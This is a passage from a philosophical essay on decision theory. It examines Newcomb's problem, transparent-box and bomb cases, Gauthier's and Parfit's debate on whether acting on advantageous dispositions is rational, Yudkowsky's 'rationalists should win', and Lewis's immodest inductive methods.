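This holds whenever q is above one in 800. (Greene, who assumes a nearly perfect predictor, puts the threshold at one in 1,000.) It isn't clear how anyone could assign the probability, even though the requirement looks easy to meet. Someone without evidence has no obvious reason to think it more or less likely that the present is before July 2017.

Even if we could assign these probabilities, the results would be strange. If the agent's initial credence is spread evenly over 80 years, the theory will recommend two-boxing if the predictor makes its forecast in about the first 36 days, and one-boxing if the forecast comes later. The size of the prizes matters too. Greene calculates that if q is one half and the predictor is nearly perfect, the agent will refuse to give up the smaller prize once it is worth more than $500,000. In all of these cases, a disposition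 to one-box would have earned her more.

In his dissertation, Greene proposed a repair that he called inceptive maximisation. The agent keeps her current evidence about the problem and asks which plan would have had the highest causal expected utility at the beginning. In Newcomb's problem, this plan includes one-boxing, because the forecast had not yet been made. In the smoking lesion problem, it includes smoking, because no plan could have affected who has the lesion.

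The agent should use the plan that looks best before any forecast is made, because there may be more than one predictor. Suppose one psychologist gives you $1 billion if she predicts that you will accept a $1,000 offer, and a second psychologist later gives you $1 million if he predicts that you will refuse it. Accepting is the better plan before either forecast, but refusing is the better plan between the two. People who refuse usually end up many millions of dollars poorer than people who accept.

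Greene then had to decide what "the beginning" meant. He leaned towards the beginning of everything, not of the agent's life, because it seemed arbitrary to treat a forecast made shortly after her birth differently from one made shortly before. On that reading, she should take one box however old the forecast is. By 2018, Greene no longer gave a decision theory credit for a forecast made before its follower was born, a line he had earlier called arbitrary. He also suggested that FDT might avoid the problem of dates, because it considers what follows logically from a decision procedure's output, not when anything happens.

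### Acts that go badly

If it is rational to act on any disposition worth having, then some very odd acts are rational. In a case that Parfit takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now pointless, so he will soon leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them.

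Gauthier answered that these acts are good for the man, since they convince the robber that he is insane. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts then do only harm, but they are still rational on Gauthier's view because they come from an advantageous disposition.

This counts against the premise as Gauthier stated it, but a narrower version can survive. The robber leaves because he expects the man not to open the safe, and he doesn't care what happens to the manuscripts. A man who could convincingly refuse and otherwise behave normally would protect his children just as well. Yudkowsky and Meacham evaluate what an agent would do in each situation, so they can approve of the refusal and condemn the rest of the man's behavior. They would say that insanity was only the best disposition he could get at short notice.

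Chappell's post adapts Parfit's other case, which is about threats. Joe, the victim, makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which is normally an advantage. Then someone threatens him by mistake, and he ignores the threat and dies in the explosion. MacAskill's bomb case has the same form. The agent sees the bomb in the left box but takes that box anyway to save $100, because this is the best policy against such an accurate predictor. In both cases, the harmful act is also the one that makes the disposition valuable, so the narrower premise doesn't exclude that act.

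The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that someone threatens only people he expects to give in, and that he judges people wrongly with probability e. Giving in costs c, and ignoring the threat costs a larger amount, D. The average losses are then:

People who would ignore the threat: e × D

People who would give in: (1 − e) × c

If e is small enough, it is better to be someone who ignores threats, even when D is enormous. With the costs in the virus case, refusing is the better policy as long as the researcher misjudges fewer than 40% of agents. Once he has released the virus, however, his error rate no longer matters, and the agent must choose between losing $150 million and losing $100 million. Likewise, the error rate doesn't matter to someone who can see the bomb, who must choose between her life and $100.

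Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is less shocking, but it also requires the agent to take a loss she can see. She gives up $1,000, which may not trouble her when the other box holds a million. A philosopher who thinks a good disposition makes it rational to leave the $1,000 needs some reason to deny that it also makes it rational to burn.

At least one difference might supply a reason. The agent who leaves the $1,000 has already received a million dollars for being the sort of person who would leave it. Joe and the agent with the bomb have gained nothing from their dispositions on this occasion, because somebody misjudged them. On Gauthier's later view, this difference is decisive. An agent who had planned to take the left box whatever she saw would be worse off carrying out the plan than if she had never made it, so his view allows her to abandon it and save her life. It also allows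 an agent who sees the million to keep to a plan to leave the $1,000.

This combination is attractive to anyone who mainly wants to respect intuitions about these cases, but less so to someone who judges theories by outcomes. MacAskill's predictor would foresee that followers of Gauthier's later view take the right box when they see the bomb, so they would nearly always find a bomb on the left and lose $100. The view also doesn't help with Parfit's revised story. The man would have died long ago if he had never started to ignore threats, so even if he dies now, he is better off than he would have been without the disposition.

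### What the replies assume

Supporters of judging policies can reply that the bad case is rare and that the term e × D already includes every death the policy causes. If the policy still has the lower average loss, it makes no sense to count a death again when it occurs. This is more or less Demski's answer to MacAskill.

The reply is correct about policies, but it assumes that we are judging policies. The agent in front of the bomb can agree with every figure in the calculation. Her policy looks good because it saves someone $100 in an enormous number of cases, and she knows that she isn't in any of them. If she cares only about what happens to her now, she needs a reason to give those cases any weight. The policy was best before she saw the bomb, but that gives her a reason only if she should still choose as if she hadn't seen it, which MacAskill denies.

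One comment on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues instead that an agent who would deviate from the good disposition would never have had its benefits, because acts come only from dispositions. A computer program could take both boxes after the predictor had forecast one-boxing only if its code contained an instruction to do so. The predictor would have read that instruction and would not have made that forecast. The commenter concludes that only dispositions are of interest. Gauthier argued similarly that the farmer can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it.

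Chappell says his claim is purely theoretical. He wants to distinguish the concept of a desirable disposition from that of a rational act, whatever combinations people can manage in practice. Someone who agrees with him can say that the luckiest person would be disposed to take one box but somehow take both.

Against a predictor that never errs, the commenter seems right that nobody will be so lucky, and that judging an act separately from the disposition behind it has no practical use. But the reply doesn't work for Joe's case and the bomb case, which depend on a mistake. Joe didn't get the benefit of his disposition this time, so he can't lose it by giving in. He would have lost it on other occasions, if people had known that he would give in on this one. The reply then amounts to the claim that the policy is better on average, and it needs the same assumption that we should judge policies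 rather than acts.

Joe would not have done better with a policy of ignoring all threats except those people make by mistake. People who understand him will threaten him only by mistake, so with that exception he would give in to every threat he received. Similarly, someone who always takes the left box will find a bomb there only if the predictor has made an error. If she makes an exception for errors, she will take the right box whenever she sees a bomb, and the predictor will put a bomb on the left nearly every time. An agent gets the full benefit of such a disposition only if she would act on it even when doing so kills her.

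Comparing winnings doesn't show whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition. Parfit points out that under the standard theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent, people should also acquire the most useful dispositions if they can. On this theory, as on Gauthier's, the man on the island should make himself ignore threats. The theories differ only on whether he is rational when he ignores the last one. If followers of both theories acquire the same dispositions, they will do the same things and end up equally well off. Their results would differ only if people who thought an act irrational had more trouble becoming disposed to do it.

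*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's formulation and compares the result with CDT. It accepts that the usual appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either theory. It argues that we should instead choose the theory that better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality, and that this is the disposition-based one. But people use the idea both to assess dispositions, which they have good reason to do when raising a child or choosing a business partner, and to decide how to act, as the agent who can see the bomb must do when choosing a box.

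## The objection that "reasonable" only means what the current standard approves

Philosophers who reject a theory because an agent following it would burn, or leave $1,000 behind, rely on their sense of which choices are reasonable. Yudkowsky questions that sense in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He imagines a causal theorist objecting that nobody could take only one box without believing that the choice affects its contents, and that this belief is unreasonable because the predictor has already left. Yudkowsky answers that he can just take the box without the belief, and that he doesn't mind being unreasonable. He then suggests that "reasonable" may only refer to decisions "in conformance with our current ritual of cognition", and asks what else would determine whether a decision seems reasonable.

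A "ritual of cognition" is the standard someone currently uses to judge whether a choice is reasonable. Yudkowsky used the phrase to criticize people who take both boxes, but a critic can also use it against Yudkowsky's own method.

### The remark as a reply to two-boxers

Suppose a two-boxer calls one-boxing unreasonable because it gives up $1,000 when nothing the agent does can change what is in the opaque box. She is applying CDT's standard, but whether to keep that standard is what she and the one-boxer disagree about. Her judgment that one-boxing is unreasonable therefore isn't independent evidence for the standard.

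This reply is fair, but it only removes one piece of evidence for two-boxing and supplies none for one-boxing. It also doesn't answer arguments that start from premises one-boxers accept. In Nozick's example, a friend who has seen inside the opaque box would still advise the agent to take both. Most people, whatever they think of CDT, think one should follow the advice of a better-informed friend with the same goals, so a one-boxer needs a reason to make an exception here.

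One-boxers also judge what is reasonable by a standard of their own. Yudkowsky writes that never envying other people's mere choices is part of how he defines rationality. When he criticises Rachel for envying Irene, he applies this definition to someone who doesn't share it. If Rachel can't use her standard to show that one-boxing is unreasonable, he can't use his to show that two-boxing is.

### The remark as an objection to judging by outcomes

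A critic can say that Yudkowsky's procedure only gives people a new standard. Once they have adopted it, they will call one-boxing reasonable for the same sort of reason that two-boxers now call it unreasonable. Written out, the objection runs:

1. To call a choice reasonable is just to say that it fits the standard of reasoning one uses at present.
2. Judging by outcomes leads people to adopt a new standard, which they take from the agents who do best.
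3. Once they have adopted it, "reasonable" will mean "fits the new standard".
4. Any standard therefore counts as reasonable while people use it, whatever its faults.
5. So nobody can correct a standard by asking what is reasonable, and judging by outcomes can't show that one-boxing is reasonable. It can only get people to call it that.

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is right, and compares disputes about this to disputes about the best programming language rather than the chemical structure of benzene. It focuses on the word "better" rather than "reasonable", and argues that there are several ways to read the seemingly obvious claim that one theory is better than another if its choices lead to better outcomes, and that different readings favour different theories.

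### Seeming reasonable and being reasonable

The objection depends on a claim about what "reasonable" means. Yudkowsky says only that the word *may* refer to conformity with our current standard, and he asks what makes a decision *seem* reasonable. People's impressions plausibly come from the rules they have learned. Someone who learned a faulty method of addition will think its answers look right. But when she says that a sum is right, she doesn't mean that it agrees with her method. If she did, she could never discover that the method was faulty, but she can discover this by counting.

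If "reasonable" only meant what the speaker's current standard approves, a one-boxer who calls one-boxing reasonable and a two-boxer who calls it unreasonable wouldn't disagree, because each would be saying something true about their own standard. And no one could wonder whether their current standard was reasonable, since it would be reasonable by definition. Philosophers have wondered about this for more than fifty years. They may all be confused, but Yudkowsky's remark isn't enough to show that.

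Yudkowsky does sometimes write as if he could define the word himself, saying that "rationality" is just the label he uses for his beliefs about how to win. When Parfit complained that Gauthier's theory approved of crazy acts, Gauthier similarly said that "rationality" was a technical term in their debate. Parfit replied that he had been asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. Gauthier wanted to show that people's ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and he couldn't do that by giving the word a new meaning. A causal theorist could likewise accept Yudkowsky's use of the word and still ask which boxes she ought to take.

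A weaker form of the objection is only about what seems reasonable. If people adopt a standard that recommends one-boxing, one-boxing will come to seem obviously reasonable to them. They shouldn't find this reassuring, because two-boxing would have come to seem just as reasonable if they had adopted CDT. This warning is sensible and supports Yudkowsky's advice to look at results instead.

But people's impressions don't follow their theories as closely as this suggests. Meacham listed some of his own theory's advice as counterintuitive. Defenders of EDT work hard to show that their theory permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which they would have little reason to do if abstaining had come to seem reasonable to them. When part of a theory's advice looks wrong to the philosophers who hold it, they have a reason to revise or reinterpret the theory.

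### Whether anyone can count winnings without a standard

"Every rule is up for grabs," Yudkowsky writes, "except the rule of winning." This answers the objection only if people can tell who is winning without first choosing a standard. If they can, they could reject a standard because its followers lose, even if everyone currently thought it reasonable, just as they could reject a method of addition because counting gave a different answer.

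They can do this for the money itself, since both sides agree on how much each player takes home. The two sides disagree about how much of that money to credit to the player's choice. As Schwarz objected to Ahmed, any way of grouping the players for comparison already favours one side.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* states the difficulty more generally. A physical agent does whatever its make-up and the laws of physics lead it to do, so asking how it would have fared had it chosen differently means imagining that something had been different. The post lists eight things people might imagine or compare when they ask whether one decision theory is better than another. One is a miracle that overrides the agent's make-up at the moment of choice. The forecast then no longer has to match the choice, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more and CDT is the better theory. Another is a comparison between actual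 agents who more often choose as EDT recommends and those who more often choose as CDT recommends. EDT is then better, almost by definition. The miracle could also happen earlier, when the agent acquires its make-up, or the comparison could be between programmers who build different kinds of agent.

The post also doubts that Newcomb's problem offers a real choice. It imagines a man who has fallen from the top of the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" advises him to float gently to the ground. He would be much better off if he did, but that doesn't count in the theory's favour, because he can't. The post claims that someone facing an infallible predictor is in a similar position, since she can only choose what it foresaw. One reader replied that floating is the right choice for anyone who has the option, and that a decision theory isn't flawed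 just because nobody will have that option. The two cases also differ in that the man will fall however much he wants to float, while the one-boxer would take both boxes if she decided to.

Another reader questioned what counts as an outcome. Someone buys a car for $10,000, swaps it for a motorcycle and then swaps that for a sports car, paying $5 each time, and sells the sports car for $9,995. He ends up with no vehicle and $15 less, but he has had the use of three vehicles and may think the money well spent. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he measures success by whatever the agent cares about. He would also have to accept that two-boxing wins for a woman who has always hated leaving money on a table more than she wanted to be a millionaire. He would object only if she adopted that preference to make two-boxing look better.

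The rule of winning can still eliminate some standards. Someone whose standard required her to walk away from both boxes would get nothing. She would have gained at least $1,000 by taking both, whatever they held, and people with almost any other theory would be richer on average. Her standard does badly by every comparison, and it would even if everyone thought it reasonable. Newcomb's problem is harder because CDT does best by some comparisons and EDT by others, and the rule of winning doesn't specify which comparison to make.

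The following year, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop saying that rationalists should win, because people thought he meant that anyone who called herself a rationalist would get whatever she wanted. He considered saying instead that rationality is "systematized winning". He had meant that someone who systematically and predictably loses to supposedly irrational people should reconsider what she thinks is rational. This makes losing a reason to re-examine a standard, which is easier to defend than the claim that losing refutes it. A two-boxer can re-examine her standard and still conclude that the predictor gave her less to choose from.

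### Adopting a rule before and after the prediction

Followers of a standard don't have to approve of it. One can ask whether, by that standard, they ought to replace it.

Take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor examines an agent on Friday, and on Monday she looks into both boxes and chooses. The predictor is right 90% of the time about whether she would leave the $1,000 on finding the second box full. Suppose that she can permanently change the rules by which she chooses, and is considering this one: leave the $1,000 if the second box is full, and take it if the second box is empty. Otherwise she will take everything she sees. The average payoffs are:

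With the new rule: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Without it: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

A follower of CDT should adopt the rule on Thursday. The predictor hasn't examined her yet, so adopting the rule will make the predictor much more likely to fill the second box. By Sunday, adopting it can no longer affect what is in the box. If the box is full, the rule will cost her $1,000 on Monday, and if it is empty, the rule will make no difference, so she should refuse.

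A follower of EDT should adopt the rule on Thursday and would still have reason to adopt it on Sunday. The predictor foresaw her Monday choice regardless of when she settled on her rules, so adopting this rule is good evidence that the box is full. Once she has seen the million, adopting the rule is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't know, and she should refuse to adopt it.

UDT, which ranks whole policies in advance, recommends the rule on all three days, because the ranking ignores what she has learned since.

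| | Thursday, before the forecast | Sunday, after the forecast but before she looks | Monday, when she sees the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Adopt the rule | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Adopt the rule | Adopt the rule | Refuse |
| UDT | Adopt the rule | Adopt the rule | Adopt the rule |

In 2008 Yudkowsky, who was working on AI that could modify itself, inferred that an AI that followed CDT would rewrite itself to take one box if it considered in advance that it might meet Newcomb's predictor. An agent with access to its own source code can easily commit itself to a choice.

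An agent who rewrote herself in this way wouldn't become a one-boxer in general. On Thursday, CDT recommends one-boxing only against predictors that have yet to examine her. If another predictor had examined her on Wednesday, CDT would recommend adding an exception and taking both of its boxes. Her new rule would then treat two equally good predictors differently because of the day she rewrote her rules, whereas UDT would one-box against both.

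The Thursday column contradicts the claim that any standard counts as reasonable while people use it, because by CDT's own calculation the agent ought to stop following CDT. But the table doesn't show which standard is right, because each row applies that standard's own test. UDT gives the same answer throughout, but a rule of burning one's money every day would be just as consistent. UDT's answer stays the same only because it ignores what the agent has learned, which is what causal theorists object to.

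### Useful beliefs about what is rational

The agent may find it easier to keep her new rule if she comes to believe that leaving the $1,000 is rational. If so, CDT recommends on Thursday that she acquire that belief. One-boxers might treat this as an admission that leaving the money really is rational.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects an argument of this form. He supposes that people can't hide their intentions, and that nobody would trust them unless they believed it rational to keep promises even at a loss to themselves. According to the theory of self-interest, they should then acquire this belief. Some people conclude that keeping such promises is rational, because they assume that if it is rational to make oneself believe an act is rational, then the act is rational. Gauthier took much the same step, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall describes as moving from the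 theory that agents should accept to the correct theory.

Parfit's counterexample is the original version of the coconut story. In it, the man on the island is already a slave, and he can come to ignore threats only by believing that ignoring them is always rational. This belief will almost certainly end his slavery, so according to the theory of self-interest, he should acquire it. When the other man later demands the coconut, the former slave acts on his belief and dies. It was rational for him to acquire the belief, but Parfit, who calls the man "rationally irrational", thinks this doesn't make the belief true or the act rational.

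Parfit also has an argument that doesn't depend on reactions to the coconut. The belief that it is rational to keep promises that are against one's interest contradicts the theory of self-interest. People who hold this belief must therefore think the theory is false, so they can hardly defend the belief on the ground that the theory implies they should hold it. If one false theory implied that people should believe the Earth is flat, and another that they should believe the Moon is blue, this would be no evidence for either belief. In his later article, Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with a similar objection to Gauthier. Gauthier's theory is incompatible with the theory of self-interest, so it is false if the theory of self-interest is true. If the theory of self-interest is false, its implications about what people should believe don't matter.

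The same reasoning applies to CDT's advice on Thursday. If CDT is true, leaving the $1,000 on Monday is irrational, however useful it was to believe otherwise. If CDT is false, its advice about what to believe doesn't support leaving the money.

One-boxers could instead object that a theory must be defective if it requires people to stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing and denies that this is a defect. Under the theory of self-interest, people should do what is best for them, so if giving up the theory is best for them, they follow it by giving it up. It is natural to hope for the simpler case, in which the best theory of rationality requires everyone to believe it, but Parfit sees no reason to assume that the truth is simple.

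### When winners believe something false

Gauthier later stopped relying on the theory of self-interest and argued directly for his own theory. But Parfit thinks Gauthier's main claim was still that people would be better off if they accepted his theory. That is a practical reason to accept it, as a cash prize would be. Only an epistemic reason, a fact that makes the theory likely to be true, would support it. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and he conceded that these beliefs could be false. Parfit's version of the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Even without a demon, some people might benefit from a belief about rationality and others from its opposite, and both beliefs can't be true.

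Someone who chooses a standard of reasoning by looking at who wins could make the same mistake. Suppose a predictor gives $1 million to everyone who believes that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row. The believers get rich, but the coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails.

Yudkowsky can exclude this game because it rewards people for how they think rather than what they choose. A comment on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* replies similarly to Chappell, whose example is a demon that tortures people for being rational. It says that TDT and UDT are meant for situations where the world responds only to what someone would do, so people who favour them needn't care about a case where a "ritual of cognition" alone determines the punishment.

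The predictor could pay for a choice instead. After a coin lands heads five times, it offers a bet that wins $1 if the next toss lands tails and loses $2 if it lands heads. The bet loses 50 cents on average, but it will attract anyone who thinks the chance of tails is above two-thirds. The predictor has already given $1 million to each person it expected to take the bet. This game satisfies Yudkowsky's condition, and people who believe strongly enough in the fallacy will do very well. But so will a person who knows the bet loses money on average and is disposed to take it anyway, as a one-boxer is disposed to give up $1,000.

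Winnings in such a game can be evidence that it is good to take the bet, but not that the coin is likely to land tails. If all the winners believed the fallacy, a theorist who wanted to learn from them would have to copy their choices but not their reasoning. Parfit would add that some people may be unable to take the bet without believing the fallacy, and that they would then have a practical reason to believe it.

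### The parallel with belief

Yudkowsky says people shouldn't distinguish the reasonable choice from the winning one, just as they shouldn't distinguish the reasonable belief from the one most likely to be true. If the belief someone calls reasonable isn't the one that seems likely to be true, she has either misunderstood what "reasonable" means or misjudged what is likely.

People would give up a standard of belief that kept leading them to falsehoods, however reasonable it seemed. But the belief most likely to be true can still be false, as when a doctor reasonably relies on a very accurate test that turns out to be wrong. To judge which belief is most likely to be true, she has to weigh the evidence, which already requires a standard. Similarly, an agent who wants to know which choice will win must work out what would follow from each, and CDT and EDT differ on how to do this. A two-boxer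 can therefore agree that the reasonable choice is the winning one, and say that two-boxing wins.

The predictor that pays people to believe a fallacy creates a further problem. Yudkowsky uses "rational" for his beliefs about both accuracy and winning, but here the belief that wins is inaccurate. Gauthier accepts that rational beliefs might be a curse if something rewarded irrational ones, and claims that no theory could avoid this. Parfit points out that a theory could easily avoid it by calling any reasoning rational if it is in the reasoner's interest, but nobody would think this an improvement. He concludes that it is also no objection to a theory of rational choice that following it can leave people worse off.

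A supporter of judging by outcomes can reply that beliefs are supposed to be true, while choices are supposed to get people what they want, so only standards of choice should be judged by their followers' losses. Parfit's comparison doesn't remove this difference. However, a causal theorist agrees that choices are supposed to get people what they want. She thinks they should do so through their effects, and the difference between belief and choice gives her no reason to change her mind.

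### Revising a standard from within

Scientists and philosophers face a related problem when they assess ways of predicting the future. Lipton observes in *Tracking Track Records* that people often use induction to assess inductive methods, for example by looking at how well a method did in the past. They may still discover that one of their own methods is unreliable. A woman who forecasts rain from the ache in her knee can keep a diary and find that the ache doesn't predict rain.

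Decision theorists can proceed in the same gradual way, testing one part of a standard while relying on the rest. Yudkowsky's procedure, for example, relies on the theorist's present beliefs about the world, which nobody in the debate about Newcomb's problem disputes. The follower of CDT who adopts a new rule on Thursday also relies on such beliefs, and she concludes by her own standard that she should change that standard. So people can correct a standard while using it, which is enough to refute the objection in its general form. But people who start from different standards may reach different conclusions. On Sunday, the follower of EDT has reason to adopt the rule and the follower of CDT has reason to refuse it, although they agree about everything the predictor did.

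In prediction, success can also serve as an external measure. *In Search for Optimal Methods* discusses the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's idea of meta-induction, which applies induction to prediction methods themselves. The simplest version, "imitate the best", copies the prediction of whichever method has the best record so far. It doesn't assume that ordinary induction is the best method, so if a clairvoyant had a better record, the imitator would follow her. Yudkowsky is similarly willing to abandon the laws of probability if some other way of reasoning does systematically better.

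One commenter on *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* applied the same idea to the boxes, writing that a rational person starts with the facts, and that the facts are that everyone who took one box won big. But records of choices are harder to use than records of predictions. If two forecasters disagree about whether it will rain on Tuesday, Tuesday's weather shows who was right, and their forecasts don't affect it. A one-boxer and a two-boxer usually find different amounts in the opaque box. The record shows what each got, but not what either would have got by choosing differently. Imitating the people who fared best can therefore be a mistake, as it is in Yudkowsky's example of gum and throat abscesses.

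### Standards that recommend themselves

UDT's supporters might say that a standard is more trustworthy if its followers never have reason to replace it. David Lewis examined a similar idea about belief in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. Someone choosing an accurate method needs a method to estimate how accurate each one is, and different methods may give different estimates. Lewis compares her to a reader of consumer magazines that each rank all the consumer magazines. The rankings may differ, so she can't use them to choose a magazine until she has decided which ranking to trust.

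Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Immodesty alone is no reason to trust a method. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". But he thinks a good method must be immodest, because anyone who trusts a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate should switch to that rival.

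He then asked how many methods would pass this test, using a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Each of them adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the *k* kinds of thing that one might observe. If *s* things have turned up so far, and *s*ᵢ of them were of kind *i*, the probability that the next one is of that kind is

(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

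The higher λ is, the more slowly the method learns from experience. Suppose an urn may contain black and white balls, and the first ball out is black. If λ is 2, the probability that the next ball is black is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. If λ is 0, that probability is 1.

Lewis measured inaccuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates, and proved that for any sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. Requiring immodesty therefore selects one method for each sample. When the sample is empty, or everything in it is of the same kind, that method is the one with λ equal to 0. After drawing a single black ball, its user is certain that the next will be black. Lewis considered this plainly unreasonable. He kept immodesty as a requirement and suggested reconsidering his other assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy or the restriction to Carnap's methods.

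If we compare decision theories by expected money instead of accuracy, CDT fails the corresponding test on Thursday and passes it on Sunday. Lewis similarly noticed that which of his own methods is immodest depends on the evidence. By his reasoning, an agent who wants money and sees on Thursday that another rule will bring her more can't justify keeping CDT, but she can accept this and switch.

This doesn't commit her to thinking that CDT is false. A person who wants accurate beliefs and learns that another method is more accurate has a reason to believe what that method implies. If a person who wants money learns that another rule pays better, they have a reason to adopt it. But, as Parfit argued about useful beliefs, this is no reason to think the rule is correct about what to do on Monday. Lewis's argument is therefore stronger for standards of belief than for standards of choice.

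EDT can fail the test as well. A commenter on *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* imagined a virus that causes people to use EDT and later kills them. Using EDT would then be evidence of having the virus, so EDT would seem to recommend not using it. As in the smoking lesion problem, giving up EDT would not cure the disease.

UDT looks safer. If payoffs depend only on an agent's policy, and UDT picks the policy with the highest expected payoff, no other rule can do better by the same calculation. But this follows from how UDT ranks policies, so it is not much better evidence than the answer in the crystal ball. It also holds only if payoffs depend on policy alone. For example, if a predictor were about to reward everyone who didn't use UDT, a follower of UDT who could still change her theory would calculate that she should.

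When Lewis rejected the method with λ equal to 0, he relied on a sense of what is reasonable, which Yudkowsky would treat as weak evidence. Losses would soon have confirmed his judgment, because someone who used the method would bet everything she owned on the colour of the second ball and be ruined after enough mixed urns. Two-boxers get no such confirmation from Newcomb's problem, where the choice they find unreasonable is the one that usually comes with a million dollars.
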